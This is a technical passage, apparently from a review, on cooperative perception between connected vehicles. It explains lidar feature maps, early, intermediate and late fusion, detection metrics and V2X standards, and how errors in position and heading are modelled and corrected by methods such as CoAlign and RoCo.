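# Fusing Detections and Feature Maps from Several Vehicles: Errors of Position, Timing and Sensing

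## How connected vehicles share and combine what they detect

In cooperative perception, vehicles use radio to share what their sensors pick up, so that each one can react to things outside its own view. Roadside units (fixed posts with sensors, a radio or both) can also take part. Some researchers call much the same idea "collective" or "collaborative" perception.

Suppose a delivery truck stands at the right-hand kerb and a pedestrian steps out just beyond it, 35 m ahead of an approaching car. The approaching car is the ego vehicle, meaning the one that receives messages, fuses them and acts on the result. Its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points, gets no points from the pedestrian because the truck blocks the pulses. An oncoming car, called the collaborator, has a clear view of the pedestrian. If the collaborator's message arrives in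 time and the ego vehicle places the contents correctly, the ego vehicle can brake for a pedestrian its own sensors have not detected.

The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) simulated a similar scene in which delivery trucks hid a pedestrian from a vehicle about to turn left, with a roadside lidar in place of the oncoming car. According to FHWA's *Perception Sharing for Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Using Sensor-Data-Sharing Messages* (2026), sharing cut pedestrian collisions by up to 98% in the scenarios tested. In 2025 the agency also showed a real vehicle in Atlanta yielding to a pedestrian hidden from it by an emergency vehicle. Both are favourable cases, and FHWA lists tests under varying latency, packet loss and sensor error as future work.

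Blocked views are common in traffic. In *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can improve*, Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2026) simulated a four-lane highway with 60 vehicles per kilometre, half of them connected. (V2X, or vehicle-to-everything, is the general term for these radio links.) Using only its own sensors, the ego vehicle located about 71% of the vehicles within 50 m. When it also used messages from other connected vehicles, and the simulation included no errors, it located about 98% of vehicles, near or far.

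### From laser points to boxes

A vehicle must process its raw points with a neural network before it can share anything other than the points themselves. *PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) introduced a widely copied design for doing this on a single vehicle.

The network divides the ground into square cells, 0.16 m wide in the original, and groups the lidar points above each cell into a vertical column, or pillar. Each point starts with four numbers, its three coordinates and its reflectance. The network adds the point's three offsets from the average position of the pillar's points and its two horizontal offsets from the pillar's centre. A small learned layer turns these nine numbers into 64, and the network keeps the largest value of each across all points in the pillar. Every occupied pillar therefore has 64 numbers, however many points it contains. About 97% of pillars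 are empty in a typical scan.

The network then writes each pillar's numbers back to its place on the ground, producing a bird's-eye-view (BEV) map, a grid of the street seen from above with 64 channels per cell. Lang and colleagues call it a pseudo-image because an ordinary image network can process it. Their car detector divides an area 70.4 m ahead and 80 m across into 440 by 500 cells. Cooperative systems often use coarser cells, about 0.4 m wide.

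A convolutional network processes this map at several resolutions and stacks the results. Grids of numbers like these, computed on the way from sensor data to detections, go by the name of feature maps. The last part, the detection head, compares each location with template boxes. For cars the template is 1.6 m wide, 3.9 m long and 1.5 m high, in two orientations. The head outputs a confidence score and a set of corrections to the template's position, size and heading. During training, the target for the forward position is

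$$\Delta x = \frac{x^{\text{true}} - x^{\text{template}}}{d}, \qquad d = \sqrt{w^2 + l^2},$$

where $w$ and $l$ are the template's width and length. For the car template $d$ is about 4.2 m, so an output of 0.1 moves the box by 42 cm. Where several boxes overlap heavily, the software keeps the one with the highest score. The whole chain ran at 62 scans per second in 2018, against the 10 per second that many lidars deliver.

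Two properties of the BEV map matter when vehicles exchange it. Each cell corresponds to a location on the street only relative to the vehicle that computed the map. The meaning of the numbers in a cell depends on the network that produced them, so channel 17 in one manufacturer's network may be unrelated to channel 17 in another's.

### Sending points, feature maps or boxes

In early fusion, the collaborator sends its raw sensor data to the ego vehicle, which merges the two point clouds and runs one detector on the result. This preserves the most evidence. Even if each car has only a few points on a distant object, the detector can use them all. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *V2V4Real*, counted lidar points per object in real two-vehicle recordings. The count from one vehicle dropped steeply with distance, but it stayed high even at 100 m when the second vehicle's points were added.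 The drawback is the volume of data, and Wu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *CooperScene*, add that early fusion needs strict synchronisation.

In late fusion, each vehicle runs its whole detector and sends only the finished boxes with their scores. The ego vehicle converts these to its own coordinates and time, works out which boxes belong to the same object, and merges them. The messages are tiny, and the boxes can come from any sensor or network. But each sender discards everything below its confidence threshold, so a pedestrian whom two cars each detect with low confidence can be missing from both lists. Matching can also go wrong. Mohammadisarab and colleagues show how noisy positions lead the software to merge two different objects, or to split one object in two and so create a ghost, a detection where there is no object.

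With intermediate fusion, the collaborator sends its feature map before any detection threshold is applied. The map therefore keeps faint evidence, which the ego vehicle's network can weigh against its own. Fine geometry is lost, and vehicles can't freely mix equipment because sender and receiver need compatible networks. The size of a feature map depends on compression. Researchers usually present feature maps as more compact than raw data, but the uncompressed PointPillars grid holds about 14 million numbers, compared with roughly half a million in one scan of the lidars that Xu and colleagues used.

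These methods can be combined. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends a layered approach that shares bird's-eye-view (BEV) features for critical regions, such as blind corners, and object tracks elsewhere. In its example, a roadside unit sends only a narrow strip of features covering the blind zone, ten times a second.

It is hard to say which type of fusion is best in general. Wan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 106 papers in *A Systematic Literature Review on Vehicular Collaborative Perception* and described intermediate fusion as the compromise between accuracy and bandwidth. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* that cooperation with roadside units did better than cooperation between vehicles under early fusion, but worse under intermediate and late fusion.

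### Intermediate fusion in four steps

Lu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Collaborative 3D Object Detection in Presence of Pose Errors*, write the chain as four equations. Let $i$ be the ego vehicle and $j$ a collaborator:

$$\mathbf{F}_j = f_{\text{encoder}}(\mathbf{O}_j) \qquad \text{(encode)}$$

$$\mathbf{M}_{j \to i} = f_{\text{transform}}\big(\xi_i, (\mathbf{F}_j, \xi_j)\big) \qquad \text{(transform)}$$

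$$\mathbf{F}'_i = f_{\text{fusion}}\big(\mathbf{F}_i, \{\mathbf{M}_{j \to i}\}_j\big) \qquad \text{(fuse)}$$

$$\mathbf{B}_i = f_{\text{decoder}}(\mathbf{F}'_i) \qquad \text{(decode)}$$

Here $\mathbf{O}$ is the sensor data, $\mathbf{F}$ a feature map, $\xi$ a pose (a vehicle's position and heading), $\mathbf{M}_{j \to i}$ the collaborator's map converted to the ego vehicle's coordinates, $\mathbf{F}'_i$ the fused map and $\mathbf{B}_i$ the final list of boxes.

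Each vehicle encodes its own observations $\mathbf{O}_j$ into a feature map $\mathbf{F}_j$. Distance, occlusion and bad weather thin out or distort the observations, and these errors carry over into the feature map. Equipment also matters, since a different lidar or encoder changes the map's statistics, cell size or number of channels. The collaborator then transmits the pair $(\mathbf{F}_j, \xi_j)$, which may be compressed, partly lost or delayed over the radio link.

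The transform step, which most researchers call warping, shifts and rotates the received map. In two dimensions, a cell at position $\mathbf{p}$ in the collaborator's coordinates moves to

$$\mathbf{p}' = R(\theta_j - \theta_i)\,\mathbf{p} + R(-\theta_i)(\mathbf{t}_j - \mathbf{t}_i),$$

where $\theta$ is a vehicle's heading, $\mathbf{t}$ its position and $R$ a rotation. Take the pedestrian behind the truck. The oncoming car is 60 m ahead of the ego vehicle and 3.5 m to its left, and faces the opposite way. It has the pedestrian 25 m ahead and 6.5 m to the left. Turning that by 180° gives (−25, −6.5), and adding (60, 3.5) gives (35, −3): 35 m ahead of the ego vehicle and 3 m to its right, behind the truck. Warped cells rarely land exactly on the ego vehicle's grid, so the software interpolates between neighbours.

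Pose error enters at this step because the formula uses the estimated positions and headings of both vehicles. An error in either vehicle's estimate puts the whole map in the wrong place.

Delay is easier to overlook because the equations treat all sensor data as simultaneous. In practice, $\mathbf{F}_j$ describes the street at the moment of capture. Warping can place this older map correctly, but it moves the map rigidly and cannot update the positions of individual objects within it. A car at 15 m/s travels 1.5 m in one frame (a 0.1 s sensor cycle).

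Fusion combines the maps cell by cell. The simplest rule, from an early method named F-Cooper, keeps the larger of the two values in each channel. Later methods learn weights that depend on the maps' contents. Most errors at this stage originate in earlier steps, though a poor fusion rule can also cause them. For example, if the same car appears two cells apart in the two maps, the fused map contains two traces or one smear. The decoder must then predict boxes from a pattern that may not have appeared in its training data. It can output a displaced box, two boxes for one car, or a box where there is no object, or it can miss an object that the ego vehicle alone would have detected.

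### How researchers score the result

A detector's box never matches the true one exactly, so researchers need a rule for when it is close enough. They use intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the predicted box and the true box divided by the area the two cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(b_{\text{predicted}} \cap b_{\text{true}})}{\text{area}(b_{\text{predicted}} \cup b_{\text{true}})}$$

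Guo and colleagues compute intersection over union (IoU) on the ground plane, as we do here, while other tests use volumes. A detection counts as correct if its IoU reaches a threshold, usually 0.5 or 0.7.

A small position error can make a detection fail these thresholds. For a predicted box 1.6 m wide and 3.9 m long, with the correct size and heading, a sideways shift of 0.28 m lowers the IoU to 0.7, and a shift of 0.53 m lowers it to 0.5. Lengthwise, the corresponding shifts are 0.69 m and 1.3 m. For a pedestrian box 0.6 m wide, a sideways shift of 0.2 m lowers the IoU to 0.5. Small misalignments between vehicles therefore reduce the score at the 0.7 threshold first, and they affect small objects most.

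Average precision (AP) turns this into one number for a whole test set. The evaluator sorts all detections by confidence and, at each point down the list, records the precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of real objects found so far). AP is the area under the precision-recall curve and ranges from 0 to 1. AP@0.5 and AP@0.7 are the scores at IoU thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7. A ghost lowers precision, and so does a second box on a car the detector has already found.

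A cooperative score means little without the ego-only baseline, which is the score the ego vehicle achieves with no messages. In the equations of Lu and colleagues, this baseline consists only of encoding and decoding, with $\mathbf{F}'_i = \mathbf{F}_i$. Wan and colleagues write that all three types of fusion consistently outperform single-vehicle perception, which seems fair for good conditions. However, Lu and colleagues warn that inaccurate poses can make the cooperative result worse than the single-vehicle one.

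Cooperation can raise AP above the baseline and still do harm, because AP pools all objects. A system that detects ten extra parked cars far away but loses one nearby cyclist may still score higher. Guo and colleagues therefore compare the results with and without cooperation object by object. They call an error misleading if the ego vehicle alone had the object right and cooperation made it wrong, and miscorrected if the ego vehicle alone had it wrong and cooperation failed to fix it. Either error can be a missed object, a badly placed box or a box around nothing, which makes six patterns. Wan and colleagues also see a mismatch between the usual metrics and the purpose of cooperation.

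Most published scores come from a few datasets. The facts below about the first four come from Xu and colleagues, who built V2V4Real. Wu and colleagues built CooperScene.

| Dataset | Origin | Who shares | Lidar frames | Labelled 3D boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPV2V | Simulated (CARLA driving simulator) | Vehicles | 11,000 | 230,000 |
| V2XSet | Simulated (CARLA) | Vehicles and roadside units | 11,000 | 230,000 |
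| DAIR-V2X | Real, Beijing | One vehicle, one roadside unit | 39,000 | 464,000 |
| V2V4Real | Real, Ohio, 410 km of road | Two vehicles | 20,000 | 240,000 |
| CooperScene | Real: intersections, highway ramps, parking lots | Three vehicles, one roadside unit | 59,000 | 344,000 |

CooperScene also contains measurements of the radio link, C-V2X (cellular vehicle-to-everything), the standard vehicles and roadside units use to exchange messages directly. A simulator provides exact poses and clock times, so testers can add controlled amounts of error, but its traffic and sensor data are tidier than those from a real road. Real recordings already contain errors. Wu and colleagues cite a timing mismatch of 30 to 50 ms between the participants in both DAIR-V2X and V2V4Real, so results reported as "without noise" on those two datasets still include timing error.

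### What the standards allow vehicles to send

Vehicles from different makers can cooperate only if they use the same message format, and the agreed formats carry lists of objects. In Europe, *Collective Perception Service* (2023), from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), specifies the format. Each message gives a reference time and position, followed by up to eight containers. The five container types describe a sending vehicle, a sending roadside unit, the sender's sensors, the regions they cover and the objects perceived. Each object must have an identifier, a measurement time and a position. Speed, acceleration, size and class are optional. Every position or motion value comes with an error range at the 95% confidence level. None of the containers is designed for feature maps, although ETSI designed the format so that later versions can add containers.

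The American counterpart, *V2X Sensor-Sharing for Cooperative and Automated Driving* (2022), from the engineering standards body SAE International, also defines data elements that describe detected objects. FHWA used this standard's message in its hidden-pedestrian case. SAE's newer *Cooperative Perception Concept of Operations* (2025) surveys the types of data that participants could share, but it is an information report, not a message standard.

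Mohammadisarab and colleagues attribute the choice of object lists to the limited radio spectrum, which raw data and features would strain. The field's history probably also contributed. Wan and colleagues recount that early research concentrated on object-level messages and led to these standards, and that computer vision researchers later broadened the field. Engineers building for the road still choose object lists. In *CooperDrive* (2026), the developers rejected feature sharing for their test vehicles because the methods they examined needed over 660 Mbps, compared with 0.09 Mbps for boxes.

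Standards still adopted object-level sharing as of late October 2026, according to Boban, Bazzi and colleagues (2026) in *6G-Enabled Cooperative Connected and Automated Mobility*. They expect 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, to make larger transfers increasingly feasible. They also note that no V2X system is yet in use on a massive scale, though some car models in Europe have the Wi-Fi-based radio.

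Even with more bandwidth, two vehicles could use each other's feature maps only if they agreed on the layout of the grid, the meaning of its channels and how the sender rounds the numbers. *Sense Smarter, Think Better* (2026) reports that such shared definitions are largely absent. In *Wireless Communication as an Information Sensor for Multi-agent Cooperative Perception*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2025) attribute the difficulty to the black-box nature of neural networks. Feature sharing therefore remains mostly a research technique. Song and colleagues point out that even the methods meant for mixed equipment mostly assume that all participants can share data and models and train together, which competing carmakers have little reason to do.

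## Errors of position and heading, and how they are corrected

Warping uses the position and heading of two vehicles, and each vehicle can only estimate its own.

### Where pose errors come from

A satellite receiver works out its position from the travel times of radio signals. Between tall buildings, some signals reach the antenna only after bouncing off a facade, and the detour makes the satellite seem farther away than it is. *Towards Collaborative Joint Perception and Prediction* (Wan, Keen and Vinel, 2026) reports that the resulting errors can exceed 3 m.

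Real-time kinematic (RTK) positioning corrects errors that the atmosphere and the satellites introduce. A reference station at a known location measures these errors and sends corrections to receivers in the area. Under an open sky, this typically reduces the error from metres to a few centimetres. But the station can't correct for signals reflected off a facade next to the car, because its own antenna doesn't pick up the same reflections. *V2VLoc* (Lin, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists tunnels, blocked satellites, jamming and spoofing (the broadcast of fake signals) as conditions in which positioning degrades or fails even with RTK.

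Many self-driving cars also locate themselves by comparing their lidar scans with a stored 3D map of the road. *Learning to Communicate and Correct Pose Errors* (Vadivelu, Ren and colleagues, 2020) states that 99% of this method's errors are well below 0.2 m. A car with a good map may therefore have a much smaller position error than the 0.6 m that researchers often test, while a car that relies on satellites in a dense city may have one several times larger.

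When satellite signals drop out, the vehicle falls back on accelerometers and gyroscopes. These measure changes in motion, which the software adds up, so small errors accumulate into drift. A gyroscope with a constant error of 0.01° per second puts the heading off by 0.6° after a minute. If the lidar is mounted half a degree askew and the calibration doesn't account for it, every point rotates by half a degree, which has the same effect as a heading error and doesn't average out over time. *A Survey on Intermediate Fusion Methods for Collaborative Perception* (Yazgan et al., 2024) also lists poor synchronisation as a cause. At 15 m/s, a pose recorded 20 ms before or after the lidar scan is 0.3 m off.

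### How far an object moves in the warped map

Suppose an object stands at the true position $\mathbf{g}$ on the street. The collaborator measures where the object is relative to itself, then uses its own estimated pose to place the object on the street. If its position estimate is off by $\delta\mathbf{t}_j$ and its heading estimate by a small angle $\delta\theta_j$, in radians, it places the object at

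$$\hat{\mathbf{g}} \approx \mathbf{g} + \delta\mathbf{t}_j + \delta\theta_j\, J(\mathbf{g} - \mathbf{t}_j),$$

where $J$ turns a vector 90° to the left. The last term is the heading error times the distance from the collaborator to the object, and it points at right angles to the line between them. The ego vehicle then converts this location into its own coordinates using its own faulty pose, which adds two terms with the opposite sign. In total the object moves by

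$$\mathbf{e} \approx \delta\mathbf{t}_j - \delta\mathbf{t}_i + \delta\theta_j\, J(\mathbf{g} - \mathbf{t}_j) - \delta\theta_i\, J(\mathbf{g} - \mathbf{t}_i).$$

With $d_i$ and $d_j$ for the object's distances from the ego vehicle and the collaborator, the worst case is

$$|\mathbf{e}| \le |\delta\mathbf{t}_i| + |\delta\mathbf{t}_j| + d_i|\delta\theta_i| + d_j|\delta\theta_j|.$$

A heading error in either the ego vehicle or the collaborator displaces objects more the farther they are from the vehicle with the error. An error of 0.6° (0.0105 radians) moves an object 50 m away by 0.52 m, which is more than one 0.4 m cell, even if both positions are exact. Close to the vehicle with the wrong heading, the displacement is almost zero, so a warped map can fit well in one region and badly in another.

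The errors of the two vehicles can add up or cancel. In the example of the pedestrian behind the truck, the pedestrian is 35 m from the ego vehicle and 26 m from the oncoming car. If both heading estimates are 0.6° too far to the left, the errors add up because the vehicles are on opposite sides of the pedestrian. The pedestrian's estimated position then shifts 0.63 m sideways, and a box 0.6 m wide no longer overlaps the true one. If one estimate is 0.6° too far to the left and the other is 0.6° too far to the right, the shift is only 0.14 m.

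Cars tolerate more. For a box of width $w$ that has the correct size and heading but sits a distance $s$ too far to the side,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{w - s}{w + s}.$$

If the predicted box for a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide is shifted sideways, its IoU with the true box falls to 0.7 at a shift of 0.32 m and to 0.5 at 0.6 m. A heading error of 0.6° alone therefore shifts the box enough to reach the AP@0.7 threshold at a distance of about 30 m and the AP@0.5 threshold at 57 m. This calculation applies most directly to objects that only the collaborator detects. Where the ego vehicle has its own lidar points on the car, the fusion network can use them to place the box correctly.

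Researchers usually simulate pose errors by adding normally distributed noise to the true poses. A noise level of (0.6 m, 0.6°) means a standard deviation of 0.6 m in each horizontal coordinate and 0.6° in heading. However, the same noise level can produce different amounts of error between vehicles. Vadivelu and colleagues add noise to every vehicle independently, while Song, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *A Cooperative Perception System Robust to Localization Errors*, add it only to the collaborator. Adding independent noise to both vehicles makes the error in their relative pose about 1.4 times as large as adding it to one.

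Distance can make the error much larger. In tests by Vadivelu and colleagues with noise of 0.4 m in position and 4° in heading, the relative position of two vehicles had a root-mean-square error of 2.56 m, more than six times the position noise. Most of this must come from the heading, since a 4° error shifts the estimated position of a vehicle 35 m away by 2.4 m.

### Losses in tests with pose noise

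In 2022 Lu and colleagues compared eight earlier methods with their own, CoAlign, after training every model with noise of 0.2 m in position and 0.2° in heading. On OPV2V, with noise of 0.6 m and 0.6°, F-Cooper's AP@0.5 fell from 0.834 to 0.604. The AP@0.5 of V2VNet, which combines the feature maps with a graph neural network, fell from 0.935 to 0.841.

The losses look worse at the stricter threshold (AP@0.7), where F-Cooper fell from 0.602 to 0.376 and V2VNet from 0.740 to 0.504. The ego-only baseline in the same study scored 0.703. V2VNet was already below this baseline with noise of 0.2 m and 0.2°, and F-Cooper was below it even without noise.

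The same noise reduced accuracy far less on DAIR-V2X, where F-Cooper lost only 0.042 AP@0.5. One likely reason is that these real recordings already contain errors, so models trained on them do not learn to depend on perfect alignment.

Early fusion is the most sensitive to pose errors by some measures. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vehicle-to-everything Autonomous Driving*, trained models with exact poses and tested them with noisy ones. With position noise of 0.6 m on DAIR-V2X, early fusion lost 70.5% of its AP@0.5, much more than intermediate or late fusion did. On the simulated V2XSet, late fusion also dropped sharply.

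Song and colleagues found that position error harmed early and late fusion about equally in their OPV2V tests. With an error of 0.6 m, early fusion fell from 0.85 to 0.25 AP@0.7 and late fusion from 0.80 to 0.24, compared with 0.60 for the ego vehicle alone. At 0.4 m, every uncorrected method they tried was already below the ego-only baseline.

These results make sense given what each method combines. In early fusion, a misplaced point cloud gives one car two sharp outlines. In late fusion, the same error produces two boxes that overlap too little for the software to merge. In a feature map, cells 0.4 m wide and several rounds of convolution blur small shifts, and the network can learn to allow for them.

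Vadivelu and colleagues found heading noise far more harmful than position noise, but Liu and colleagues found it generally less harmful on V2XSet. Geometry can explain both results. One degree of heading error shifts an object 57 m away by one metre. Most detectable objects are closer than that, so one metre of position error usually does more harm than one degree of heading error. But Vadivelu and colleagues paired each 0.1 m of position noise with a full degree of heading noise, so heading noise dominated beyond about 6 m in their tests.

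Normally distributed noise is also only a substitute for real errors. Lin and colleagues ran a lidar localisation network and found that its errors depended on the surroundings and were distributed differently from random noise. Detection scores also differed between the two kinds of error.

Other tests of this kind have been more reassuring. When Lu and colleagues replaced normal noise with Laplace noise, which produces more large errors, CoAlign's AP@0.7 on DAIR-V2X fell only from 0.570 to 0.566 at the highest noise level. Vadivelu and colleagues added a constant bias to the noise, and their corrected system still performed well above the ego-only baseline.

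### Correcting the pose with a trained network

The easiest defence is to train the fusion network on noisy poses. When Vadivelu and colleagues trained V2VNet this way, it became much more robust, but it also discarded useful information from accurate messages and scored worse when there was little noise. They therefore built a correction that works in three stages before and during fusion.

In the first stage, the ego vehicle warps the received map with the noisy pose and stacks it on its own map. A convolutional network compares the two and outputs a shift in each direction and a rotation. If a building corner appears three cells further left in the received map than in the ego vehicle's own, the network can learn to shift the received map back.

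The next stage makes the corrections consistent across vehicles. Each pair of vehicles yields two independent estimates of the same relative pose, one in each direction, and they rarely agree exactly. With several vehicles, an error between A and B also conflicts with what A and C, and B and C, have estimated. The algorithm looks for one pose per vehicle that fits all the estimates as well as possible. It assumes a Student's t-distribution, which allows for occasional large errors, and gives each estimate a weight

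$$w_{ji} = \frac{o_{ji}\,k}{k - \log p(\hat{\xi}_{ji} \circ \xi_j) - \log p(\hat{\xi}_{ji}^{-1} \circ \xi_i)}.$$

Here $\hat{\xi}_{ji}$ is the estimated relative pose, $\circ$ chains two poses together, $o_{ji}$ is the share of the two maps that overlaps, and $k$ is a constant. The less probable an estimate is given the current poses, the larger the denominator and the smaller its weight. The algorithm alternates between updating the poses and updating the weights. With only two vehicles there is nothing to cross-check, and the algorithm averages the two estimates.

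Last, another network gives each corrected map a score $s_{ji}$ between 0 and 1, and fusion uses the weights

$$a_{ji} = \frac{s_{ji}}{\alpha + \sum_k s_{ki}}.$$

The learned constant $\alpha$ allows all the weights to approach zero together. Without it, they would always add up to 1, and the ego vehicle would have to use the maps even when all of them were bad.

On simulated scenes with up to seven connected vehicles, noise of 0.4 m in position and 4° in heading cut V2VNet's AP@0.7 from 0.90 to 0.35. The regression network alone restored it to 0.77, adding the consistency stage raised it to 0.82, and adding the weighting raised it to 0.86. The full system lost almost no accuracy when the poses were exact. With noise of 0.2 m and 2°, uncorrected V2VNet got worse as soon as a second vehicle joined, but with correction, more vehicles improved detection.

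The main drawback is that the regression network needs training examples in which the true relative pose is known. Lu and colleagues point out that producing such examples from real roads by correcting the recorded poses offline is expensive and imperfect.

### Matching boxes with a pose graph

CoAlign corrects pose errors without needing the true poses. It uses the fact that a parked car has only one position, so if two vehicles place it half a metre apart, at least one of their poses or detections must be wrong.

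Each vehicle first runs its own detector, which outputs boxes and estimates their uncertainty as variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ for position and $\sigma_\theta^2$ for heading. The collaborator sends its boxes, pose and feature map to the ego vehicle, which converts all the boxes to common coordinates and groups those that lie close together. Each group counts as one object.

This gives a graph with two kinds of nodes, vehicles and objects, and a line from a vehicle to every object it detected. Let $\xi_j$ be the pose of vehicle $j$, $\chi_k$ the pose of object $k$, and $z_{jk}$ the object's pose relative to the vehicle, as the vehicle's detector measured it. The consistency error is

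$$\mathbf{e}_{jk} = z_{jk}^{-1} \circ (\xi_j^{-1} \circ \chi_k).$$

The expression in brackets gives where vehicle $j$ should have detected the object if both poses were right. Combining it with the inverse of the actual measurement gives the difference between the two. This difference has two position components and one angle, which are all zero if the expected and actual measurements agree.

CoAlign then adjusts the poses of the collaborators and the objects to minimise the weighted sum of squared errors

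$$\sum_{(j,k)} \mathbf{e}_{jk}^{T}\,\Omega_{jk}\,\mathbf{e}_{jk}, \qquad \Omega_{jk} = \text{diag}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_x^2}, \frac{1}{\sigma_y^2}, \frac{1}{\sigma_\theta^2}\right).$$

A box with a position uncertainty of 0.5 m counts 1/25 as much as one with an uncertainty of 0.1 m. The ego vehicle's pose stays fixed, even though it may be wrong. This is fine for fusion, which needs only the relative pose, but it doesn't correct the ego vehicle's position on the road. Once the standard solver has converged, the ego vehicle uses the corrected pose to warp the feature map.

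The correction also applies to objects that only one vehicle detects. If three parked cars that both vehicles detect appear 0.6 m too far to the left in the collaborator's map, the ego vehicle shifts the whole map 0.6 m to the right, including the pedestrian it can't detect itself.

On OPV2V with noise of (0.6 m, 0.6°), this cut the median relative pose error by 75%. CoAlign also fuses the maps at several resolutions, because a given shift spans fewer cells in a coarser map. An ablation, which tests a system with parts removed one at a time, separates the two effects. With multi-resolution fusion alone, the noise lowered AP@0.7 from 0.914 to 0.768. With the pose graph and uncertainty estimates added, the noise lowered it from 0.912 to 0.868. Correcting poses helped late fusion even more, raising its AP@0.7 from 0.239 to 0.672, still below the 0.730 that the ego vehicle reached alone with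 the same kind of detector.

### Too few objects, or the wrong ones

All matching of this kind depends on objects that both vehicles detect. If the software uses only the positions of the boxes, it needs two shared objects to determine both the shift and the rotation, because with only one, the collaborator's map can still turn around that object. If the software also uses the heading of each box, as in CoAlign's equations, one object is just enough to solve for the relative pose, but the software then has no extra measurement with which to check whether the box or the match is wrong.

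Even with two objects, the accuracy of the heading estimate depends on how far apart they are. Suppose the two vehicles' detections of each object disagree at random by about 0.2 m crosswise. The heading estimate is then uncertain by about 0.5° if the objects are 30 m apart, and by 1.6° if they are 10 m apart, which may be larger than the original heading error.

Matching works best where the two vehicles detect the same things, but cooperation is most valuable where the collaborator detects things that the ego vehicle can't. In a tunnel or on an empty road there may be nothing to match. Song and colleagues' method switches to cooperative mode only if the two vehicles have objects in common. *FeaKM* (2025), which matches distinctive points in the feature maps instead of boxes, sets a minimum number of matched pairs that varies with the driving scenario. Matching can also use fixed structures.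 Yazgan and colleagues describe a method, FPV-RCNN, that matches the positions of poles as well as vehicles.

Matching two different cars can be worse than leaving them unmatched. Least squares spreads the error over all pairs, so if one of five pairs joins two different cars 3 m apart, the estimated shift is wrong by up to 0.6 m. An error of 0.6 m is enough to lower the IoU to 0.5 for every car that only the collaborator detects. The uncertainty weights don't help, because both boxes may be very accurate even though they belong to different cars.

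Evenly spaced rows of parked cars are especially likely to produce a wrong correction that looks right. If cars stand side by side every 2.5 m and the pose is off by more than 1.25 m along the row, each box lies nearest to the wrong car. Shifting the map by one whole parking space then removes nearly all the measured error.

Pose correction can fail badly. FPV-RCNN has a correction step, but in tests by Lu and colleagues on OPV2V, its AP@0.7 fell from 0.840 without noise to 0.200 with noise of 0.6 m in position and 0.6° in heading. Ignoring the reported poses altogether would also be unwise. MASH does so, and its AP@0.7 was 0.198 at every noise level.

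OptiMatch, the system of Song and colleagues, shares only boxes and has two safeguards against wrong matches. It computes the distance between every ego box and every received box, then finds the best overall assignment, in which a box can be left unmatched for a fixed penalty. It then picks a few of the matched pairs at random, calculates the shift and rotation that best align them, and counts how many of all the pairs this brings within 0.25 m. It repeats this many times and keeps the result with the highest count. A single wrong pair has little influence because a solution that relies on it will fit few of the others, but this protection is lost if most pairs are wrong.

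On OPV2V with 1 m of position noise, OptiMatch still reached 0.68 AP@0.7, while early fusion fell to 0.17. With exact poses, however, OptiMatch scored 0.76 and plain late fusion 0.80, so unnecessary correction lowered accuracy. OptiMatch also introduced heading errors of up to about 1° in a test where the original headings were exact, which is consistent with the earlier point about closely spaced objects.

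### Matching again after each correction

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *RoCo* that CoAlign groups nearby boxes incorrectly when the scene is crowded or the pose error is large, and that the wrong groups then lead to wrong poses. Their method uses the neighbours of each box as well as its position, because a pose error moves all of the collaborator's boxes together and so leaves the arrangement of cars around each car unchanged.

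For box $p$ from the ego vehicle and box $q$ from the collaborator, RoCo computes a similarity

$$S(p,q) = \frac{1}{|N_p|}\sum_{m \in N_p} \exp\left(-\lVert T_{pm}T_{qn}^{-1} - I \rVert_F\right) + \lambda\, e^{-\text{dis}(p,q)}.$$

$N_p$ contains the neighbours of $p$ that have a match, and $n$ is the collaborator's match for neighbour $m$. $T_{pm}$ describes the position and heading of $m$ as seen from $p$, and $T_{qn}$ describes those of $n$ as seen from $q$. If the two arrangements are identical, the product of the matrices is the identity $I$ and each term of the sum equals 1. The second part gives a higher score to boxes that are close together.

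The procedure runs in a loop:

1. Pair each box with the nearest received box within a limit of a few metres.
2. Calculate the similarities, discard pairs that score below 0.5, and find the one-to-one matching with the highest total.
3. Adjust the poses with a graph much like CoAlign's.
4. Move the received boxes to their new positions and match again, until the matches stop changing.

A rough correction based on mostly correct pairs should move the boxes closer to their true partners, so the next round can fix the remaining pairs. The method assumes that each vehicle detects objects accurately on its own.

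RoCo's gains over CoAlign were modest. At (0.6 m, 0.6°), it scored 0.582 AP@0.7 against 0.570 on DAIR-V2X, and 0.710 against 0.701 on V2XSet. The largest gain was on V2XSet at (0.4 m, 0.4°), where it scored 0.773 against 0.730, but this depended on using a distance limit of 2 m in the first step. Huang and colleagues got 0.725 with a limit of 1 m and 0.731 with 3 m, so changing the limit by a metre removed most of the advantage. The best limit on DAIR-V2X was 3 m, and on the road the limit would have to be chosen without knowing how large the pose error is.

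### Aligning point clouds and recognising the street

Vehicles can also align their raw lidar points. The classic method, iterative closest point (ICP), pairs each point in one cloud with the nearest point in the other, finds the shift and rotation that bring the pairs closest together, and repeats. It uses walls, kerbs and poles as well as vehicles. But ICP needs a good initial estimate of the relative pose. Also, two cars that face each other scan opposite sides of the same objects, so many points have no true match.

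*Bridging the Gap Between Point Cloud Registration and Connected Vehicles* (2022) describes a system that first finds the objects both vehicles have scanned, then narrows the point clouds to the region where they overlap, and then aligns them. The points still have to be sent, a burden that led Vadivelu and colleagues to rule out point-cloud alignment for their setting.

Lin and colleagues avoid the need for shared objects. In their system, each vehicle runs a network, trained in advance on the streets, that predicts where each lidar point lies in the world. The software then finds the vehicle pose that best fits these predictions. The network also predicts its own error $\varepsilon$, and the vehicle sends a confidence of $1/(1+\varepsilon^2)$ along with the pose. The receiver's alignment network uses this confidence when it corrects the remaining offset between the maps.

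In simulation without satellite positioning, the best of these localisation networks had an alignment score of 98%. FreeAlign, which matches the arrangement of shared objects, scored 60% even though it received the true boxes, and ICP scored under 1%. Training the network requires recordings from earlier drives through the same streets. A construction site or a new road layout could presumably reduce its accuracy, but these tests don't cover such changes.

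### Correcting the boxes themselves

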